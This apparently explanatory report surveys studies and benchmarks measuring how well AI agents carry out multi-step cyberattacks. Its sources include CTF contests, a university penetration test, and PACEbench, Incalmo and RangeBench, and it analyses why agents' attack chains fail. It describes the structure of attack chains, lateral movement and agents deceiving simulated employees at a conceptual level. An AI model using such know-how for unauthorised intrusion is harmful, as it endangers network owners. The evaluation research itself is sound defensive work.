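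Budget limited some AI teams as well. One team, 0ca, began with a free model and tried OpenAI's Codex agent only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges, two of them rated hard. But 120 teams with different models and budgets all failed on the same three challenges, so budget probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

### The 2026 competition data

Hack The Box ran its main contest for corporate security teams again in 2026, this time allowing human teams to use agents. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts, of which 46 were active. These accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. They were most common among the top teams, appearing in 17 of the best 25. Hack The Box cautions that this doesn't prove the agents caused the high placings, since good teams may have adopted agents earlier.

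The figures also exclude any help people got from a chatbot while using their own accounts. In another article, Hack The Box argues that competition organizers now need to ask whether teams relied on AI, where it helped and what it cost.

Teams got faster each year. Half of all recorded solves came within 26.1 hours of the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two to three to 15. The strongest agents of 2026 can't explain most of the speedup, because 9.8 of the 12.3 hours saved came between the 2024 and 2025 events, before those agents existed. The challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed from year to year, and Hack The Box says it cannot isolate a single cause. The published data don't identify the challenges that agents failed.

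### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 to look for flaws. The professionals' written instructions were to work as they normally would, with no rule about AI assistants, so some may have used them.

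The researchers also built an agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and assigns jobs to sub-agents that work in parallel. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears its memory and starts a new session, so it can run much longer than ordinary agents. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the time they had asked the professionals to work.

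Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical complexity. The table shows some of the 15 results. Codex and CyAgent are existing agents, and CyAgent comes from *Cybench*.

| Tester | Findings | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
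| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its rank depends little on how the researchers weighted the two. The winner got a head start by studying the network from outside before the official session began.

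ARTEMIS raised false alarms at a higher rate than the professionals did. Of the professionals' 71 findings, the researchers rejected one as invalid and one as a duplicate. They rejected two of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS and five of 11 from the other. In one case ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the response "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, and took this to mean that it had logged in. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen.

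Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh and had 55% of its findings accepted. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

When ARTEMIS and CyAgent both used GPT-5, ARTEMIS's better scaffold made almost no difference on isolated puzzles but a large one on a long, open-ended job. On *Cybench*, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference of about one puzzle. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. The network result rests on a single run of each agent, though the gap is wide.

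Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave anyone control of a Windows computer. ARTEMIS, which relied on text commands, visited the same system but could not operate its graphical interface, so it reported some minor configuration faults and moved on. Using text commands helped it with an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the login page. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

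Lin and colleagues then picked four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength. It found each flaw at least once. The researchers concluded that it struggled more to recognise a promising pattern than to carry out the attack.

The network had defences, but the university's IT staff knew about the trial and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since commercial ones usually last one to two weeks.

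### RAND's agents and last year's volunteers

RAND, an American research institute, had earlier given volunteers eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The volunteers included novices and people with technical backgrounds, some of them in security. Those who could use the leading chatbots of August 2025 did not do significantly better than those who couldn't, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

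In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts that needed no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

The study gives strong evidence that the agents had become good at these challenges, but less direct evidence about novices. The researchers operated the agents themselves and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same. The models were also newer than those in the volunteers' attempt, and could run commands instead of only giving advice. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by building on what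 a different model had left on the target system.

### Speed, breadth and depth

The evidence that AI works faster than people comes from puzzles. In NeuroGrid, the best AI teams took about a quarter as long as humans on the challenges they solved, and RAND's agents succeeded in less than an hour where people had mostly failed in eight. This advantage disappeared on the university network, where ARTEMIS typically went longer between submissions than the professionals did. In the same ten hours, its better version produced nine valid findings, while the top professional produced 13.

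"Breadth" covers two abilities, and humans did better at one and AI agents at the other. The best human team in NeuroGrid could handle every kind of challenge, while the AI teams had gaps in at least two fields. The agents were better at pursuing many leads at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel and assigned one to each promising lead as it appeared. One of the strongest human professionals noticed a badly protected directory server early on, meant to return to it and never did.

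In late 2025, people were better than AI agents at getting deep into a network. The top professionals tended to use a flaw they had found to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and went on to the next target. RAND's results don't contradict this, because they show newer agents doing well on standalone challenges.

Even the university trial was a limited test of long, multi-step attacks. Its total score was the sum of the scores for individual findings, so a tester who used one machine to reach a second and then a third earned points for each flaw found along the way, but no extra points for reaching the third machine.

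## 2025 to early 2026: tests that separate single tasks from attack chains

An agent could pass a separate test on every step of the museum break-in and still never reach the list of valuations. It might find the staff password on the ticket server but not try it on the office computer. Single-task tests can't reveal this failure because the tester supplies whatever the previous step would have produced.

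*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a trade-off in testing a single stage of an attack. Such tests show more precisely where an agent is weak, but they start the agent from an idealised position and leave out the information that a real attack carries from one stage to the next.

*PentestEval* (2025) tested language models on both single stages and whole attacks. Across six stages of a penetration test, the models did worst at choosing an attack and writing the exploit, averaging about 0.25 on those two. In whole attacks, a system called PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its instructions and 31% when software did. Two fully autonomous agents succeeded 3% and 6% of the time. Weak exploit writing alone could make many whole attacks fail, so these low rates don't show that joining the stages was the problem.

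A test of whether an attack's length itself matters would have to change only the number of steps the agent must join, and keep the steps themselves, the information and the budget per step the same. The main tests of 2025 only partly did this.

### CAIBench: 70% on knowledge, 20–40% in contests

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of test, from multiple-choice questions to contests between AI teams. It reports success rates of about 70% on tests of security knowledge and 20–40% in multi-step contests between attackers and defenders.

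In these contests, two AI teams each receive a copy of the same vulnerable machine. Each team tries to break into the other's copy while repairing its own and keeping it running. Alias1, a model from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics, played 20-minute matches on ten machines. Against GPT-5 it won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4 it won on three, tied on five and lost on two.

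The 20–40% is therefore the share of machines on which one model beat another. That share might not change if both models became twice as good. A quiz score doesn't depend on an opponent, so the gap between the two figures can't measure how much ability models lose over a long task. The ties are more informative, because many of them came from a lack of successful attacks, according to the match records.

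CAIBench also contains a fairer comparison, with the opposite result. Four of the models attempted both the *Cybench* puzzles and a set of ten cyber ranges that required several stages of attack, and all four did better on the ranges. GPT-5 scored 60% on the ranges against 28% on the puzzles, Alias1 50% against 31%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% against 46%, and Alias0, another of the company's models, 30% against 14%. These results don't show that long attacks are easier than short ones, because Sanz-Gómez and colleagues rated nine of the ten ranges easy or medium, gave agents twice the allowance per attempt on the ranges and used a different scaffold.

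### PACEbench: the same flaws, alone and in chains

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, came closer to a controlled comparison, because they reused the same flaws in different arrangements. Their 32 challenges are of four kinds:

- Single (17 challenges): one machine with one known flaw.
- Blended (seven): several programs or machines that the agent can reach from the start, without knowing how many are vulnerable.
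- Chained (five): three flaws each, with some machines reachable only through others.
- Defended (three): a simple known flaw behind an up-to-date web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests.

Each vulnerable target holds a flag, and a model had five attempts at each challenge.

| Model | Single | Blended | Chained | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.2% | 26.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
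| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 21.0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29.4% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table omits two of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero throughout, but its responses were so slow and erratic that the researchers suspected refusals or a fault in the service. GPT-5-mini's scores in the October 2025 version don't add up to its published total.

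The chained scores include partial credit. Claude's 26.7% matches four of the 15 flags in the five chains, and Liu and colleagues write that nearly all complete successes were on single targets. In one chain, agents took over the outermost server but got no further into the network.

Excluding the defended targets, Claude's score fell only between the single and blended challenges, before any step depended on another. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the harmless machines mixed in with the vulnerable ones, but five of the seven blended challenges, including the one they give as their example, contain no harmless machines. The step limit may be a better explanation. Agents had up to 80 steps for a single target and 150 for every other kind of challenge, which leaves 50 per target when there are three.

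The chained scores would fall even if joining steps were no harder than doing them separately, because an agent stuck on the first machine never gets to try the second. If Claude had a 41% chance at each link, its success rate on single targets, it would collect about 22% of the flags in chains of three. It collected 27%, so its result gives no sign that joining steps adds difficulty. The same calculation predicts about two flags each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but Gemini got none and o4-mini got one. These numbers are too small to settle the question, and the calculation ignores differences between the flaws.

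Liu and colleagues also altered some flaws to force the agent to follow the chain. In one case they removed a way to bypass a login page, so the agent needed credentials from the previous machine. This made the step harder and the attack longer.

The scaffold also affected the score. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in CAI, a scaffold from Alias Robotics, its chained score was 20 percentage points lower (one flag instead of four).

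The zero scores on defended targets are evidence about defences rather than about long attacks, since each challenge had only one known flaw. The firewalls had no publicly known weakness, so the agent had to discover a way past them. A model could fail at that one very hard step even if it had no trouble with long attacks.

### Forty simulated networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested agents on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. Agents had five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each, to steal data or gain full control of important machines. An earlier version of the study used ten networks, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025).

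An agent succeeded if it obtained at least one critical asset in at least one attempt. This standard was lenient, since one network, modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, held 48 databases, and data from any one of them was enough. Even so, the best existing set-up succeeded in only three of the 40 networks. It used Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote its own commands and followed instructions that the researchers had prepared with a security expert.

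Singer and colleagues examined logs from this set-up with three different models and found four kinds of error:

- Between 47% and 90% of the tasks the agents attempted were irrelevant, such as attacking a service that had no flaw.
- Another 6–41% were relevant, but the agents carried them out wrongly. A faulty exploit did more damage than a single failure suggests, because it also hid every flaw further along the chain.
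- The agents controlled captured machines by unreliable means, which became harder to sustain as the chain grew.
- Old output filled the models' working memory. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

The group then built Incalmo, a system in which the model chooses the next goal, such as searching a machine or moving to another one. Conventional software works out the commands, runs them and records what the agent has found. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded on all five attempts. It collected every critical asset in only nine networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

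Further tests on ten of the networks make it less likely that the models could already plan an attack and only needed help with typing the commands. With Incalmo, each of ten models succeeded on six to nine of these networks. When the researchers replaced the five broad actions with 19 ready-made smaller ones, every model failed on every network, even though the models could still consult the records and a tool that suggested routes through the network.

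The models didn't have to invent commands in this version either, so supplying working commands was not enough. The broad actions also reduced the number of decisions a model had to get right in a row. Of the 2025 comparisons, this one probably came closest to isolating the effect of chain length, because the networks, models and records stayed the same. But chain length wasn't the only difference, since the broad actions also contained expertise, such as how to match a machine's flaw to a known exploit.

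In a smaller test, agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced Incalmo's conventional software. The system failed in all three networks tried when the agents handled all five kinds of action, but succeeded in all three when they handled only the moves between machines. The agents had only ten turns per action, and this limit may have caused some of the failures.

The model still made planning errors with Incalmo's help. In the three networks where it never succeeded, the attack required one search from outside the network and another from inside, and the model did not seem to understand that the two could give different results. In other runs it obtained one asset and stopped, although it could have found more routes in the records.

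The study compared different set-ups on long attacks but had no matching set of short ones, so its results don't show how much worse an agent does as the chain grows. All the flaws were already known, and nobody defended the networks. Anthropic writes in its summary of the research that how such agents perform against active defences needs more study.

### CyScenarioBench: tasks, paths and campaigns

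Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or repair their own mistakes. Its tests therefore have three levels. The task level tests one skill, such as writing code. The path level requires a sequence of steps along one route to the goal. The campaign level simulates a full attack, with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information.

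The routes come from attack trees, which start with the attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it, with the conditions each step requires. In the museum, one branch to the archive might run through the password on the ticket server and another through a deceptive phone call to a curator. Both would require access to an office computer before the last step.

Irregular bases its trees on real attacks, then builds new simulated networks around them. Some include monitoring tools that react to the agent, or simulated employees it can try to deceive. The company keeps these scenarios private too, so outsiders can't check how realistic or difficult they are.

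Irregular records where a run goes wrong as well as whether it succeeds. It lists four main failures, which might look like this in the museum:

- Context drift: after a long search, the agent forgets that it has already found the staff password.
- A wrong branch: it keeps looking for flaws in the ticket page when it could move on to the office computer.
- A dead-end plan: it prepares to copy the archive from a machine that has no connection to it.
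- Weak troubleshooting: it mistypes the password, sees the login fail and decides that the password must be out of date.

An agent with any of these faults might still pass a single-task test. For example, if a tester gives it the password and asks it to log in, the agent doesn't have to remember the password or decide where to use it.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had solved most of the company's single tasks, including hard ones, while no model it had tested had solved any of its scenarios. The extra steps may not account for all of this large gap, because a campaign also adds monitoring, misleading options and missing information. Comparing the task and path levels would better isolate the effect of adding steps, provided the same steps appeared in both. Irregular's description of the three levels gives no scores for such a comparison,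 and the company calls its measures of how errors build up "coarse-grained".

Irregular later proposed a way to rate the difficulty of a whole scenario, which helps to separate long attacks from hard ones. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, experts rate each step, usually from 0 to 10, by how hard it would be for a person. The scenario's rating is then:

D = o/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

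Here s₁ to sₙ are the ratings of the n steps, and o is a separate rating for planning and coordination. Because of the exponentials, the total depends mostly on the hardest step. Before coordination is added, ten steps rated 3 come to about 5.3. If one of them is rated 8 instead, the total is about 8.1, barely more than that step alone. Coordination can add at most two points.

Irregular applied the formula to a published ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole exercise 5.4. Coordination accounts for about 0.8 of the two-point difference, and the other nine steps account for the rest. The scores are expert judgements of difficulty for humans, and an AI agent may find different steps hard. But an agent that failed this exercise could have failed because it coordinated the steps poorly. In a scenario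 with one step rated 8, it might fail at that step however well it handled the others.

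## Why chains fail: small error rates multiplied over many steps

The 2025 tests did not show how much of the failure on long attacks comes from length alone, but it could be much of it. The museum attack, for example, takes four steps to reach the list of valuations. An agent that succeeds at each step 87% of the time would complete all four about 57% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87).

### From 25% to 82% over ten steps

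If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) explains that this formula assumes every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the attempt.

| Success per step | Ten steps | Thirty steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
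|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 87% | 25% | 2% | 5 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 69 steps |

The last column uses the formula rearranged as H = ln s / ln p, where H is the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s.

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 87% to 98% would look like a modest gain on a test of single steps, but it would more than triple the success rate on a ten-step chain. On a thirty-step chain, a tester who made ten attempts would probably see no successes before the improvement and five or six after it. Someone who looked only at complete runs might conclude that the agent had gained a new ability, when it had only become more reliable at things it could already do. This may be one reason why complete runs of long ranges such as The Last Ones appeared so suddenly in spring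 2026.

The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is. To double the feasible chain from four steps to eight, an agent's success rate per step has to rise from about 84% to 92%. Doubling the chain from 16 steps to 32 takes a rise of only two percentage points, from about 96% to 98%. Scores on short tasks may therefore level off while the feasible chain length keeps doubling.

### The half-life model

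It is hard to say what counts as a step, since logging in to a computer could be one step or five. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford avoided this problem by counting the minutes a person would need. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material:

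S = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which was within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues usually found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, so success usually fell more gradually than a half-life implies.

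People's success rate fell even more gradually as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. The data also combined people of different abilities, which would produce a similar pattern.

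Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. For every model tested, the best fit had a falling rate, so an agent that got through the early part of a task became less likely to fail. The rate fell faster for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. With a falling rate, agents should do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

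This conclusion may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a curve of success against task length doesn't show how the failure rate changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, far more than the 25% that a one-hour half-life predicts. The failure rate would appear to drop after the first hour, although it is constant within every task.

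Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a similar two-hour task, since either way the agent has to work for two hours without failing. If failures become rarer as a task goes on, the single long run should succeed more often, because the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first.

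Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the earlier of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, they suggested a rising rate for most of the strongest models, but for none when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

A rising failure rate could mean that errors build up during a task, or that difficulty grows faster with task length for AI than for people. We can't tell which from METR's data, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao also had to assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. So the half-life is still a convenient rule of thumb, but there is no good evidence that agents fail at a constant rate.

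### Errors that lead to more errors

The pⁿ formula also assumes that steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task designed to require no planning or factual knowledge. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, nearly all got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

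To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the models could see. When they replaced every wrong answer with the right one, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at that turn. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it did not go away in larger models.

Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes others more likely, can't lower the success rate given by pⁿ, because that formula assumes the first mistake ends the attempt. It matters when the agent can repair mistakes, because the agent is then more likely to make another mistake while correcting the first.

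Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The strongest reasoning models could also do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, both with at least 80% accuracy.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from earlier errors. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% after a single wrong attempt. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better, losing at most about six and four points respectively on any of the four mathematics sets.

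Telling the models that the earlier attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. On number puzzles, their new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure. This may explain why Cheng and colleagues found an effect where Sinha and colleagues did not. A wrong attempt at the same problem suggests a way to solve it, whereas an old running total gives little guidance on how to add the next number. Retrying a failed exploit is more like the task Cheng and colleagues studied.

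Some kinds of step also get harder during a long run, while others don't. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which models, including Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, worked through a long series of records. They made more and more errors in recognising records they had seen before, especially those from much earlier. They handled the current record about as accurately throughout, and they made no errors in keeping a running count. A single value of p for the whole chain averages over these differences.

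### RangeBench: three hops in one run

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how success falls over the steps of an attack. They joined publicly known flaws into 287 attack chains and placed each chain in four simulated networks of different sizes. They call the resulting set of 1,148 networks RangeBench.

Each network has three layers, with one vulnerable machine in each. An agent can reach the second machine only through the first, and the third only through the second. Every machine holds a hidden objective, so a single run shows how many hops (machines taken in order) the agent completed.

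In the main test, agents received a map of the network, the services to attack, the names of the flaws in those services and any credentials they needed. Each model had one attempt per network, limited to one hour and 300 turns. Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four models, completed the first hop in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. It therefore succeeded at about 87% of the second hops it reached, and at about the same share of the third hops it reached.

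| Model | First hop | All three hops | Failed later, among runs that passed the first hop | Three-hop success predicted by p³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% | 9% |

The last column uses each model's first-hop success rate as p. All four models did better than the figures in that column because they failed more often at the first hop than at later ones. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and a model that refuses to attack a network is likely to refuse at the start.

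Another reason is that the runs that get past the first hop tend to be on easier networks. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance at every hop in half the networks and a 55% chance at every hop in the other half. It would pass 75% of first hops, 80% of the second hops it reached and 85% of the third hops it reached, even though the hops within each network are equally hard. Kimi-K3's rate rose from 74% to 87% and then stayed level. The third hop may have been harder than the second without lowering the rate, because the runs that reached it were probably on easier networks. The steady 87% is weak evidence that the hops were equally difficult, and three hops are too few to show whether the rate would hold over ten.

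The time limit also affects the later hops most, because a run can't attempt them once its time is up. In the largest networks, the median run lasted 56.7 minutes for Kimi-K3, 60 for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why the last figure is above the one-hour limit. If these medians are roughly right, about half of the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in those networks ran out of time. Some of the later failures may have come from slow progress rather than a mistake.

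Adding machines unrelated to the attack also lowered success, even though the chain still had three hops. When the number of visible machines grew from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177.

The information agents had at the start made a much larger difference. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the chains when it had only the entry address and the objective, and 20.1% when it also had a network map. It completed 55.7% when it also had the target services, the names of their flaws and the credentials. The chains were the same length in all three conditions, so length can't explain the difference. The other three models improved by similar or larger factors. Jiang and colleagues caution that the flaw names may also have helped models recall public flaws from their training data.

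Missing information reduced the agent's success most after the first hop. In Jiang and colleagues' larger collection of Kimi-K3 runs, the agent with the least information passed the first hop in 46% of runs and finished 33% of those. With the most information, it passed the first hop in 74% of runs and finished 76% of those. An agent that has to find the next target itself therefore seems to have a much lower p at later hops, even if it is equally good at exploiting a flaw once it has found one.

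All these rates are probably higher than they would be on a random selection of workable chains. Jiang and colleagues kept a network only if an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a guide to each exploit, could complete the attack. When they gave Kimi-K3 the same guides and 150 of the rejected networks, it completed the attack on 12. They published no runs that began at the second or third machine, so the results don't show whether the same flaws would be easier for agents to exploit separately.

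### Retries and recovery

Kimi-K3 made a median of 138 tool calls per run. If every call had to succeed, its overall success rate of 55.7% would imply about one error per 240 calls. That error rate is implausibly low for an agent that often has to try several inputs before an exploit works. Most of its errors probably did not end the attack, because the agent could try again.

An agent with an 87% chance of success at each step has a 25% chance of completing a ten-step chain. With one independent retry at each step, its chance of getting past each step would rise to 98.3%, and its chance of completing the chain would rise to 84%.

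*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recovered from 1,403 errors in ordinary computer tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and booking flights. Without help, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The typical repair took two or three steps. In the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. Better recovery may therefore be one way that newer models complete longer chains.

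If an agent repaired errors at the desktop rate, its success on a ten-step chain with p at 87% would rise from 25% to about 55%. This estimate is still a simplification, because some errors do more damage than others. Agents that repaired none of their errors still completed 20.6% of the tasks, so some errors were harmless. Agents that repaired only some of their errors did no better, completing 18.0%, while those that repaired all of them completed 60.0%. One serious unrepaired error may be enough to make a task fail, although agents probably also repaired more errors on easier tasks.

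A more direct test of the formula compares agents' success on a chain with their success on its parts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) did this for business software, testing 19 models on separate subtasks and on chains of 20 subtasks. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that agents would complete about 41% of the chains. The agents completed 74%, excluding chains that no model ever solved.

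Not all of this gap comes from recovery. The grader checked the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so agents could skip some of the rest. The median successful run used only 14 calls for its 20 subtasks. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent did the work correctly and then delivered the final answer wrongly, so most of these failures did not come from errors piling up along the way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

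Retries are also less useful than the 84% suggests, because they are rarely independent of the first attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) documents small models repeating a call they have just seen fail. It also cites earlier work showing that a retry goes wrong more often when the failed attempt is still visible to the model.

While building RangeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that retries worked better with new information. In 77 cases, the agent checking a network failed because of its own mistakes. Another 100 turns rescued 14 of these attacks, but the same number of extra turns rescued 31 when a second agent first worked out what had gone wrong.

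An agent may have the information it needs to correct an error and not use it. Wang and colleagues had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests many of these teams could have noticed the error in time.

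Outside help can make up for this. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), automatic checks flagged faulty runs, and the researchers restarted each one from an earlier point with a hint that did not contain the answer. This raised success from 52% to 73%. *AgentRewind* (2026) also reports better results on long tasks after restoring both the agent and its environment to an earlier state.

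But returning to an earlier point doesn't help if the agent makes the same choice again. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have repeated. An attacker also can't return somebody else's network to an earlier state. If a failed exploit crashes the museum's ticket server, the intruder loses the way in, and restoring the agent from a saved copy won't restore that access.

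## Why chains fail: lost context, poor search, late feedback and small budgets

The pⁿ formula shows how the chance of failure grows with the number of steps in an attack, but not why individual steps fail. Four causes of failure should matter more in a long attack than in a bounded task. The agent may lose track of what it has found, search in the wrong places, learn too late that it has made a mistake, or run out of budget. These causes also make one another worse. For example, an agent that searches in the wrong places fills its memory with useless output and uses up its budget.

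### Lost context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. During an attack, the window fills with the agent's commands, their output and its own reasoning. When it is full, the scaffold must delete older text or replace it with a summary, and either can remove something the agent will need later, such as the museum's staff password. Even if the password is still in the window, the model may overlook it among thousands of other lines.

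Lost context was the most common problem for early models. *PentestGPT* (2023) lists it as the reason for 74 of 195 failed trials with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) reported that some agents still did much worse on multi-step work, partly because they reused little of what they learned in earlier subtasks.

Context windows have grown, but a model can do worse with more text even when all of it fits. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Sean Heelan (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find a memory flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The flaw was in ksmbd, a component of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Given about 3,300 lines of code, roughly the minimum needed to understand the flaw, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. Given about 12,000 lines, o3 found it in 1 of 100. If the extra code made no difference, a gap this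 large would appear by chance less than 4% of the time.

The extra code made the input longer, but it also gave o3 more functions to check and contained another flaw. While reading the output from the larger runs, Heelan found a report of this flaw, a similar memory error that was a zero-day. The larger input therefore made o3 less likely to find the first flaw but gave it the chance to find a second. o3 also had no tools and answered in a single response, so the trial is only indirect evidence about agents that must remember their own earlier steps.

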